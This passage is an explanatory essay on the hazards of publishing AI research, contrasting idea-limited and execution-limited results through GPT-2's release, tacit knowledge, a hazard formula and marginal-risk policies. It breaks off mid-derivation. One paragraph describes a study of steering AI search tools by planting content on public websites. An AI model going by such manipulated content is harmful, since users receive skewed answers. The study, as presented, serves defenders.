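# Idea-limited and execution-limited AI results: how hazardous is it to publish them?

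## What a research paper passes on and what it leaves out

AI researchers have a strong tradition of open publication. A group that finds a better way to build or use a model usually writes a paper about it, and some groups also post their code. This lets other people check the work and build on it, but it also makes the findings available to people who might do harm with them. Since 2019, researchers have argued about when a group should withhold something.

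One argument in that debate distinguishes results by what makes them hard to repeat. A result is *idea-limited* if most interested readers could use it as soon as they knew the idea, as with a new way of wording requests to a chatbot. It is *execution-limited* if readers who know the idea still cannot reproduce it because they lack computing power, data or engineering skill, as with training one of the largest language models from scratch. If the argument holds, publishing an idea-limited result gives readers the ability itself, while few people can act on the description of an execution-limited one. Judging the argument requires some idea of the harms at stake and of how much of a piece of work a paper can convey.

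### Harms from true information

The worry is usually called an "information hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can hurt but did not try to weigh them against its benefits, so calling a paper an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

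Parts of the catalogue apply well to research papers. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* can arise from a general idea without any specifics. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom added that a demonstration alone can help, because people who know that something is possible are more likely to try to repeat it and to succeed. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points out an especially potent possibility among facts that are already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

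For AI papers it is worth keeping three harms apart, because different readers cause them.

- **Direct misuse.** A reader takes the published method or model and uses it for fraud, propaganda or an attack. Bostrom's "enemy hazard" covers this case. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, confined their framework for publication decisions to intentional misuse and left out wider effects such as military instability.
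- **Faster development of dangerous capabilities.** Here the reader may mean no harm at all. A laboratory adopts a published training method, its models improve, and abilities that worry people arrive sooner than they would have. Bostrom described a military version: a country far ahead of its enemies that keeps inventing weapons may only hurry both sides up the "technology tree", because inventions leak.
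- **Rivals catching up.** Bostrom's "competitiveness hazard" is the risk that a competitor learns something and so weakens one's own position, with or without ill intent. A company loses sales this way and a government may lose a military lead.

The last of these harms the world only if it matters who is ahead. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, warned of the opposite danger, that secrecy gives a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. A result can also cause one of these harms without the others. For example, a method that halves the cost of training a large model helps a rival laboratory a great deal but is of little use to a swindler with only a laptop.

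### What a release can contain

A group that decides to publish still has to choose what to release, when, and to whom. It can release anything from an announcement to a finished model. The table lists the items from most to least abstract, and its last column shows what OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, chose to do in February 2019 with the language model GPT-2.

| Item | What a reader gains | GPT-2 in February 2019 |
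|---|---|---|
| The fact that something works | Confidence that an attempt can succeed | Public |
| The idea | The method in outline | Public, in a technical paper |
| Detailed settings | The numbers and small choices behind the method | Partly public, with little on how OpenAI cleaned the data |
| Code | A working program | Code for generating text, but no training code |
| Data | The material the model learned from | Withheld |
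| Model weights | The finished model, ready to run | A much smaller model only |

Different rows help different readers. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that a strong insight most helps highly capable readers who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to less capable readers, since more capable ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, matter most to people who cannot afford the training. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that researchers often leave out the models, data and code needed for a straightforward replication, frequently for practical or commercial reasons unrelated to safety.

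OpenAI did have safety reasons. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. It could write a coherent paragraph. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, online impersonation, spam and phishing among the possible misuses. The company knew that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to talk. In May it named its approach *staged release*, which meant publishing larger and larger versions, with pauses for people to study each one. A version with 345 million weights came out that month and one with 774 million in August.

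Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2* how two master's students at Brown University trained their own version of GPT-2 and put its weights online before OpenAI's full model appeared. Neither student had worked on language models before. They took the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, and kept nearly all of its settings. The data took more work. OpenAI had disclosed that its text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, so the students pulled such links from a public archive of Reddit posts, extracted the text, and removed Wikipedia pages, near-duplicates, very short documents and anything not in English. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and they tried without success to ask the GPT-2 researchers. Their model still had similar perplexity, a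 measure of how well a model predicts text, on most of the test datasets.

The students concluded that an overwhelming number of interested parties could replicate the model, but it is fairer to limit that claim to parties with the same help. Google supplied the cloud computing for the training, which the students estimated cost about $50,000. They also had Grover's code, without which two newcomers would have needed much longer. Cohen later argued, in comments to MIT Technology Review, that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and accepted that motivated people could replicate language models without its help.

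Others can now get what the students worked for at almost no cost. The students' rebuilt dataset, OpenWebText, had nearly 500,000 downloads a month by spring 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced that he had trained a model comparable to GPT-2 in three hours for about $73. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) puts OpenAI's training cost in 2019 at $43,000.

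### Knowledge that nobody writes down

OpenAI could have explained its data cleaning with another page of text. Other omissions are harder to fix, because the people who did the work could not put the missing knowledge into words even if they tried. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that most people can pick out a familiar face among a million but cannot explain how they do it. Skill and judgement of this sort are called *tacit knowledge*, or know-how.

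The best-known study of tacit knowledge in science is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), for which the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970 that it had built one. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Yet Collins reported that nobody he had spoken to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. People learned from journal articles what others had done and who had done it, but a member of the Canadian laboratory remarked that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken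 on someone who had worked there.

A written description can even make things worse, as it did with the electrodes. One laboratory passed on equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that perhaps six months and £2,000 were lost because the two British groups had not talked to each other.

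The study covered one device and a handful of laboratories, and Collins allowed that somebody might still build the laser from the literature, or reinvent it without reading any. Scientists also withheld some information deliberately, and one admitted to telling visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". So the study mixes what people could not say with what they chose to withhold. Collins later admitted in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that all his writing on the subject had conflated different types of tacit knowledge until he drafted *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

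Early builders in the laser study copied short electrical leads from working lasers without realising that the length mattered. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), Thornton asks in what sense this was knowledge, given that nobody seems to have had it. Perhaps it was not, but the copied lasers worked. Released code can help in the same way, because anyone who runs a copy of a working program benefits from choices that its programmers never noticed making and so could not have listed in a paper.

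### Collins's three kinds

Collins eventually sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, by what makes it hard to write down. *Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to be told. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind. *Somatic* tacit knowledge belongs to the body, as in riding a bicycle or touch-typing. It is harder to describe, although a scientist may still describe it from outside. Polanyi gave a formula relating a cyclist's speed and tilt to the curve that restores balance. No human rider could use it, but a fast enough robot might. *Collective* tacit knowledge comes from living among people who share a practice. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding how uneven a loaf may be takes a sense of what other people accept. Collins holds that nobody can make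 this last kind explicit "as far as we can foresee".

Each of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge has a rough counterpart in machine learning, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give examples in *What Papers Don't Tell You*. Relational knowledge may be left out when researchers reuse a module from an earlier project and don't mention it because they assume readers know the earlier work. An experienced engineer can judge from the log of a training run whether the program is working correctly, which Li and colleagues class as somatic knowledge. Collective knowledge includes standard ways of preparing data and the range in which people in a subfield normally set a given parameter. The somatic kind fits least well because the work involves little physical skill, but the knowledge still comes from doing the work and watching what happens, as in Collins's account.

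### A formal definition

Li and colleagues needed a definition precise enough to build software around. Their system, PaperRepro, uses AI agents to turn papers into working code, and on average came within about 10 per cent of the performance of the original authors' code. Their definition treats reproduction as a list of decisions. For a target paper $t$, let $\Phi_t$ be the set of all the implementation decisions that somebody must get right to reproduce its code. Let $A$ be the agent doing the work, and write $R \vdash_A \varphi$ if $A$ can correctly determine decision $\varphi$ from the resources $R$. The resources come in four nested sets:

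$$R_0 = \{D_t\}$$

$$R_1 = R_0 \cup \{(D_u, C_u) : u \in N(t)\}$$

$$R_2 = R_1 \cup \{O_t\}$$

$$R_3 = R_2 \cup \{(D_v, C_v, O_v) : v \in S(t)\}$$

$D$ stands for a paper's text, $C$ for its code, and $O$ for what comes back when somebody runs the code: error messages, training logs, test scores. At $R_0$ the agent has the target paper and nothing else. $R_1$ adds the text and code of $N(t)$, the papers that the target cites. $R_2$ adds the feedback from trying to reproduce the target itself. $R_3$ adds text, code and feedback for $S(t)$, a much broader set of papers whose authors share the same working practices. Tacit knowledge is then whatever the agent cannot settle at the bottom level and can settle at the top:

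$$K(t) = \{\varphi \in \Phi_t : R_0 \nvdash_A \varphi \ \text{ and } \ R_3 \vdash_A \varphi\}$$

A decision in $K(t)$ is relational if $R_1$ is the first level at which the agent can settle it, somatic if that level is $R_2$, and collective if it is $R_3$. Li and colleagues assume that an agent given more resources can still make every decision it could make before, so each tacit decision belongs to exactly one kind.

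The subscript $A$ makes tacit knowledge relative to the reader. An expert can infer from the text alone a setting that a newcomer would have to find in someone else's code, so the same paper has a smaller $K(t)$ for the expert. The level $R_2$ also matters, because feedback comes only from running the experiment. Running it costs little for the small models on which Li and colleagues tested their system, but when a training run costs millions of dollars, hardly anyone outside the original group will ever see the log.

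The definition also excludes any decision that the agent cannot settle even at $R_3$, so such a decision does not count as tacit knowledge. Collective tacit knowledge in Collins's strict sense, if it exists, would be excluded for this reason. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (Turner, 2013) argues that it does not exist, and that a social account of how people understand one another can do without it. $K(t)$ is best read as the recoverable part of what a paper leaves out.

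### Compute, data and know-how

Execution depends on compute, data and know-how. *Compute* is the processor time needed to train or run a model. Authors can state to the hour how much they used, but the figure doesn't help a reader who lacks the compute. *Data* is similar, except that a good description sometimes lets readers collect their own, as the Brown students did. Only *know-how* is tacit, meaning that even a conscientious author cannot fully write it down.

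Which part matters depends on what the reader lacks. A reader's *bottleneck* is the missing ingredient that is hardest for them to get. The British physicists of 1971 could afford the laser, and their bottleneck was know-how. For a newcomer who wanted a full-sized GPT-2 in the summer of 2019, Grover's code had supplied much of the know-how and Reddit had supplied the data, so the bottleneck was the $50,000 computing bill. GPT-2 was therefore an execution-limited result for most of these people. The bill has since fallen to $73, so the result is no longer execution-limited, although OpenAI's paper has not changed.

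## Why the scarce ingredient decides how hazardous a paper is

How much a paper helps a reader depends on whether it supplies the ingredient that reader is missing. Shevlane and Dafoe built their framework for publication decisions on this point. They asked how publication changes things for an attacker, meaning anyone who wants to misuse the research. One factor is *counterfactual possession*, the chance that the attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from somebody else. Another is *absorption capacity*, the attacker's ability to understand and use the published knowledge. Publication helps only attackers who would otherwise lack the knowledge and are able to use it.

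Absorption capacity depends on the paper as well as the attacker, because some papers contain everything needed to use their results. A paper that prints the exact wording of a prompt leaves the reader nothing to work out, while an outline of a training method omits the data, settings and tacit knowledge. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI misuse, included a diagram relating openness about a capability to the skill needed to reproduce it.

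### Readers in the middle

In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe compared attackers of different ability. An "Einstein" would have made the discovery without help and so gains nothing from reading about it. A "script kiddie", hackers' slang for someone who runs other people's programs without understanding them, gains nothing unless the release includes something ready to run. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the finding but would not have discovered it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe called the *Goldilocks zone*.

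Who is in the zone depends on the finding. The zone for a new way of wording requests to a chatbot includes almost anyone who can type and had not thought of the trick, while the zone for a better way to train the largest models may include only a few organisations that already have the computers and engineers. The argument about idea-limited and execution-limited results is largely about the size of this zone.

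### The argument as a formula

A little arithmetic makes the claim easier to test. For one reader, let $a$ be the chance of getting the idea without the publication, $e$ the chance of having the know-how that the paper leaves out, and $c$ the chance of having the compute. Without the publication, the reader succeeds only by getting the idea some other way and also having the know-how and the compute. If the three are independent, the chance is $a \times e \times c$. With the publication, the reader has the idea for certain, and the chance rises to $e \times c$. The publication therefore adds

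$$ec - aec = (1-a)\,e\,c$$

Each factor is between 0 and 1, so the product cannot exceed the smallest one, and the scarcest ingredient limits how hazardous the paper can be. If only one reader in a thousand has the compute, publication adds at most one success per thousand readers, however original the idea or clear the writing. When know-how and compute are both plentiful, the result is idea-limited, and the formula reduces to $1-a$. If good data were also hard to get, it would be a fourth factor.

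The table applies the formula to 10,000 readers. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real papers.

| | Prompting trick | Large training method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the idea anyway, $a$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of having the know-how, $e$ | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Chance of having the compute, $c$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Readers whom publication makes capable | 7,200 | 1.6 |

On these numbers, the prompting trick makes 4,500 times as many readers capable as the training method does, though both have the same number of readers and the same chance of independent discovery.

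The second figure is too low, though, because know-how and compute are not independent. Of the 10,000 readers, 100 have the compute and 200 have the know-how. If these were independent, only two readers would have both. But organisations that buy large clusters also hire people who can run them. If half of the 100 readers with compute also have the know-how, 50 can carry out the method once they know the idea. A fifth of these would have got the idea anyway, so publication adds 40. If every owner of a cluster could hire the missing engineers, it would add 80. The two papers then differ by a factor of 180 or 90, which is still large but much smaller than 4,500.

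The chance of getting the idea anyway also varies with the reader's skill. Someone able to train a very large model is more likely than most to think of a better way to do it. If the 50 capable readers each had an 80 per cent chance of getting the idea independently, publication would add only 10. The prompting trick needs the same correction, since a trick anyone can use is often one many people can stumble on. Raising its $a$ from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the figure from 7,200 to 900. The ranking of the two papers therefore stays the same under fairly large changes in the inputs, but the exact ratio means little.

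The link between skill and independent discovery is what produces the Goldilocks zone, as a simple model can show. Let $s$ be a reader's skill, from 0 to 1, and ignore compute. Suppose that the chance of finding the idea alone is $s$ and the chance of having the know-how is $s^k$, where a larger $k$ stands for a method that is harder to carry out. Publication then adds

$$(1-s)\,s^k$$

This gain is zero for the least and the most skilled readers and largest at $s = k/(k+1)$. For an easy method, with $k = 1$, the reader who gains most has a skill of 0.5 and gains 25 percentage points. For a hard method, with $k = 9$, the reader who gains most has a skill of 0.9 and gains about 4 points. As a method gets harder to carry out, the readers who gain most from it are more skilled, but they gain less.

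### Conditions change after publication

The formula describes one moment, but a paper stays public. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models people as weighing an AI capability's value to them against its cost when they decide whether to acquire it. Once somebody has demonstrated a capability, copying it usually gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge of the methods spreads. More and more people then find it worth acquiring, even if no government changes its policy.

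This means that $c$ and $e$ in the formula can rise years after the authors decided to publish. If ten times as many readers had the compute, and half of them still had the know-how, publishing the large training method would have made 400 readers capable instead of 40. AI agents that can do research engineering may raise $e$ in a similar way. The authors cannot take the idea back by then. An estimate made at publication is therefore a lower bound on what the paper will eventually contribute, unless someone else would have published the idea in the meantime.

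### One paper, different bottlenecks

Whether a result is idea-limited depends on the reader. Suppose a paper describes a new training method that halves the cost of a large language model. A leading laboratory has the clusters, the data and the engineers, so its $e$ and $c$ are close to 1. It lacks only the idea, so the result is idea-limited for that laboratory. A university group can understand the paper equally well but be unable to use the method at full scale, so for that group the result is execution-limited. When a paper is called idea-limited or execution-limited without naming a reader, the label describes what would limit most interested readers.

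Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reached much the same view in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which examines how AI developers could protect algorithmic insights from theft. These insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They pointed out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, whereas a thief who steals the weights of a finished model can run it at once without doing any research.

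One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. An adversary who stole the core techniques before researchers published them would not have had a usable model, but could have made any language model it was able to train much more useful, including each later generation.

They added that a thief who cannot use an insight might sell it or pass it to somebody who can. When the insight is published, the better-equipped party can read it directly. Know-how is different, because an engineer who understands the paper can join an organisation that has the compute. So it is often more useful to ask which groups could form around a result than which individuals could carry it out alone.

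The length of an idea is also a poor guide to its importance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop said that some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call. A few sentences can be enough for a listener who is able to use them, even if most people who overheard them could not.

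### Counting readers is not measuring harm

The figures of 7,200 and 40 count people who could use a result. Most of them will do no harm, and those who do will not all do the same amount. A fuller sum over all readers $i$ is

$$H = \sum_i (1-a_i)\,e_i\,c_i\,m_i\,h_i$$

where $m_i$ is the chance that reader $i$ would use the result harmfully and $h_i$ is the size of the harm. Since 7,200 is 180 times 40, the large training method is the more hazardous paper if its average capable reader would do more than 180 times as much expected harm. That is quite possible. The 7,200 may include some swindlers who write more convincing emails, while the 40 are the laboratories and governments most able to build something dangerous or to hurry everyone else into building it.

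For some harms, an execution-limited paper deserves more scrutiny than an idea-limited one. The scarce-ingredient argument works best for direct misuse by ordinary criminals, where many people have a motive but few have the resources. It is much weaker for faster development of dangerous capabilities, because the readers who could speed up that development already have the resources.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the assessment should cover all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable, since many of the others could not have worked the result out themselves. Showing that a foreign intelligence service would have worked it out anyway is therefore not enough to justify publication. If that is true, the service has an $a$ close to 1 in the formula and adds almost nothing to the sum, but a criminal gang with a much lower $a$ may still add a good deal.

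### News that something works

Authors sometimes announce a result and keep the method back. The announcement still tells people that an attempt can succeed, which is why Bostrom counted a demonstration as a hazard. It also tells them roughly where to look. In the formula it raises the chance of getting the idea from $a_0$ to some higher value $a_1$, and the total effect of publication splits into two parts:

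$$(1-a_0)\,ec = (a_1-a_0)\,ec + (1-a_1)\,ec$$

The first part comes from the news and the second from the method. If an announcement of the prompting trick raises the chance from $a_0 = 0.2$ to 0.6, the announcement alone accounts for half of the 7,200 newly capable readers, and withholding the method prevents only the other half.

A company can reveal part of an idea by selling a product that uses it, whatever it leaves out of its papers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted that outsiders can hardly detect some insights, such as a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious mark on the finished model. They said other insights are easy to notice and reverse-engineer, such as the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

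News of an execution-limited result may matter mainly because it attracts money. A manager who would not have risked millions of dollars on an uncertain training run may approve it after a rival shows that the approach works. The announcement then raises $c$ as well as $a$. Other groups still have to do the work, and even well-funded ones needed months to match GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, after OpenAI described it.

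### Would someone else publish anyway?

Researchers often argue that publishing a finding now adds almost nothing if another group would publish it next month. The formula appears to support this, since $a$ would be close to 1, but whether the argument is true depends on how often people discover the same thing independently.

For most research, independent discovery seems to be uncommon. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed several attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein models in a shared database before publication, and a study of those records found that different teams had worked independently on 2.9 per cent of the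 proteins. If somebody drops an idea and the chance that another person publishes it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, as Clancy supposes, there is still a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody has published it after 20 years. At the same rates, the value of 0.2 used for $a$ above corresponds to a wait of between 7 and 11 years.

These figures are averages over ordinary papers, and Clancy concluded that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, go further, arguing from citation data that breakthroughs are usually made independently more than once. They looked for papers that independently displace the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cite the new papers instead. This test is looser than requiring the same discovery twice, because two quite different methods can make the same older one obsolete.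 But it may be the right test for hazard if either method would serve an attacker equally well.

AI research seems at first to contradict them. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Huang looked for pairs of papers from the same year that shared no authors and had influenced later work in similar ways. Of 483,809 initial pairs, 162 passed the filters, and only four of those were on the same topic.

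Huang's own explanation weakens this as evidence about $a$. AI researchers post drafts online as soon as they finish them, so a group that comes second by a few weeks can cite the first and present its work as a follow-up. The record then shows one discovery and one extension, even though the second group would have published the same idea if the first had not. Citation data cannot easily distinguish that case from one in which nobody else was close. It seems reasonable to assume that $a$ is high for an obvious next step on a popular problem and low for an odd idea in a neglected area, but no study has measured it for hazardous AI results.

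Publishing a finding has an effect even if somebody else would have published it later, because it makes the finding available sooner. A delay may be worth having if people use it to prepare defences. If the chance that someone else makes the discovery is a constant 2.5 per cent each year, the average wait is 40 years. At 50 per cent it is two years, which is still long enough to fix some problems.

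### Judging a rule instead of a paper

Shevlane and Dafoe replied differently, arguing that researchers should judge the decision as a rule for the whole field, because everyone in the field can use the same excuse. Suppose that five groups independently find a hazardous method, and that each of the other four has an even chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one of those four publishes is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94 per cent. A group that stays silent therefore lowers the chance of the method becoming public by only six percentage points, and may well decide that silence is pointless. Each group would be right about its own effect, but if all five followed a rule against publishing, the chance would fall to zero.

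A model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a similar result for the pace of research, though it does not cover publication. Competing laboratories start with half of their resources in research, which gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one laboratory alone cuts its research to the level that would be best for all of them jointly, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their resources, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This fall is 27 per cent of what a common rule would achieve. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate that one laboratory acting alone can reduce the risk when others respond. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) argues that other researchers may imitate someone who abstains, while the attitude that others will do it anyway leads to a general lack of accountability.

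The reply is most useful to people who can set a rule, such as conference organisers or the heads of large laboratories. A single author in a field without a rule still faces the 94 per cent. A rule works only if it covers the people who might otherwise publish. For a prompting trick, these could include thousands of hobbyists who have never agreed to a rule. A discovery about training at the largest scale usually requires a large cluster, so an agreement between a handful of companies might cover nearly everyone able to make it. Restraint is therefore easier to organise for execution-limited results, even though fewer readers can use them.

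AI companies now apply the same reasoning to safeguards on their models, usually under the term *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI, one of the six, wrote in *Updating our preparedness framework* that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic requires its board and a separate trust to approve the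 risk report when a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk.

Comparing a release with what people already have makes sense. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that a model whose weights anyone can download adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. The formula's $1-a$ expresses the same idea. But each release also changes what the next one is compared with. Williams and colleagues warned of a "boiling frog" effect, in which companies accept a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model can add to them even if it can do nothing new. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1 per cent in a month, for a total increase of 10 per cent.

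Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares two baselines, a world without modern AI and one that already contains the riskiest models available, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using a developer's own earlier release as the baseline, for open-weight models in particular, because nobody can effectively withdraw the weights after release.

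Papers raise the same problem. Suppose a dangerous method has ten steps and ten groups publish one each. Each group can say that its paper added only a tenth of the method to what was already public, and the last can add that the other nine steps were available anyway. Yet the ten papers together give readers the whole method. Shevlane and Dafoe also discussed judging a whole strand of research, which would reveal this problem when reviewing papers one at a time would not.

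### What defenders gain

So far the formula covers only what attackers gain, but defenders read papers too. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, defenders, like attackers, may already have had the knowledge or be unable to use it. How much publication helps them also depends on how many more people will start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

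Software flaws often do well on all three. Once a researcher reports one, the maker can usually send users a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe complained that people debating AI publication had borrowed conclusions from computer security, where disclosure often favours defence, without checking that the conditions were the same. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* offers a possible exception in the imitation of a particular person's voice. A better imitation method helps fraudsters at once, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

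Scarce ingredients limit defenders as well. A company can test a published prompting trick on its own chatbot the same day and try to block it. Few outside researchers can study the dangers of a very large model if they have only a description of how it was trained. This was part of Cohen's case for releasing GPT-2, since people working on countermeasures needed the model itself. So an execution-limited paper may do little for most attackers or most defenders, and the small number of people who can use it does not by itself show that publishing is safer.

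*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) applies much of this reasoning to its own publication. It measures how people can influence AI search tools by placing material on public websites, and its findings are useful to anyone who wants to manipulate the answers. It argues that attackers would learn little from the paper because they could already buy such services, while defenders needed the measurements to decide what to fix first. Authors are not neutral judges of their own work, but these authors did separate the idea from the means of carrying it out by publishing the measurements and withholding the templates for generating the content.

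## Prompting and training methods that spread fast because the idea was the hard part

The prompting trick in the worked example and its numbers were imaginary. This section uses four real methods instead, published between 2021 and 2025. None is an attack, but people adopted them in public, so readers can check the dates and compare the resources each method needs. One needs only typing, and the other three need some computing. All four depend on a model that somebody else has already trained.

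### Chain-of-thought prompting

People often steer a language model by putting a few solved examples before their own question. At the start of 2022, models still did badly at school mathematics when the examples gave only the final answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working to the examples. One example starts with five tennis balls, adds two cans of three, and states that 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer. Given eight such examples, a large model writes out its own working for the next question and gets it right far more often. On GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model rose from about 18 to about 57 per cent.

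Chain-of-thought prompting involved no training. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples for the prompt by hand, did not tune the wording, and reused them for nearly all their arithmetic tests. Two co-authors then wrote their own reasoning steps for the same examples. The scores varied, but every version beat the ordinary prompt by a large margin, so the method needed hardly any tacit knowledge.

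The method improved answers only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working that made their answers worse. Few organisations could train such a large model in 2022, but OpenAI let customers send requests to GPT-3 over the internet, so a reader could try the method without training or owning a model.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the worked examples from the prompt. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it write its working, and then sent a second request for the final answer. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent. Prompting with eight worked examples still did better, at 48.7 per cent, and the added sentence did not help on commonsense questions. But the whole trick was a five-word sentence, which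 the paper's abstract gave in full.

### Low-rank adaptation

Unlike prompting, *fine-tuning* changes a model's weights by training it a little further on examples of a particular task. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight and takes far more memory than running the model. In the Microsoft paper *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) instead kept the original weights fixed and trained a small correction to them.

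A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. If $W_0$ is one of these, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The *rank* $r$ is a small number that the user picks, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. In GPT-3, $d$ and $k$ can both be 12,288, so a matrix of that size holds about 151 million weights. With $r = 4$, the correction holds

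$$4 \times (12{,}288 + 12{,}288) = 98{,}304$$

weights, which is 1,536 times fewer. Hu and colleagues corrected only two of the matrices in each layer, which brought the saving for the whole model to about 10,000. The file that stores one adapted version of GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Memory fell by much less, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the frozen weights still have to be loaded while the correction trains. Adapting GPT-3 therefore still required a cluster, as well as GPT-3's weights, which OpenAI had not released. That part of the paper was execution-limited for most readers in 2021, but a student could repeat the experiments on GPT-2 and other small public models, for which Hu and colleagues released code. QLoRA, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues published in May 2023, reduced the remaining memory by storing each frozen weight in four bits. At that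 size 65 billion weights take about 33 gigabytes, so a single 48-gigabyte processor can adapt them.

### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to improve a model's answers, is hard to run. An engineer first trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which of two answers people prefer. The main model then writes answers and learns to get higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) called this procedure complex and often unstable, and found a way to avoid both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

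Their argument starts from a known result. Take a single question. Let $R(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$, let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. The best possible model then gives the answer with probability

$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z$ cheaply, because it sums over every possible answer. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

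$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

In the usual model of human choice, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The term with $Z$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a quantity to minimise, the *loss*, that contains only probabilities the engineer can look up:

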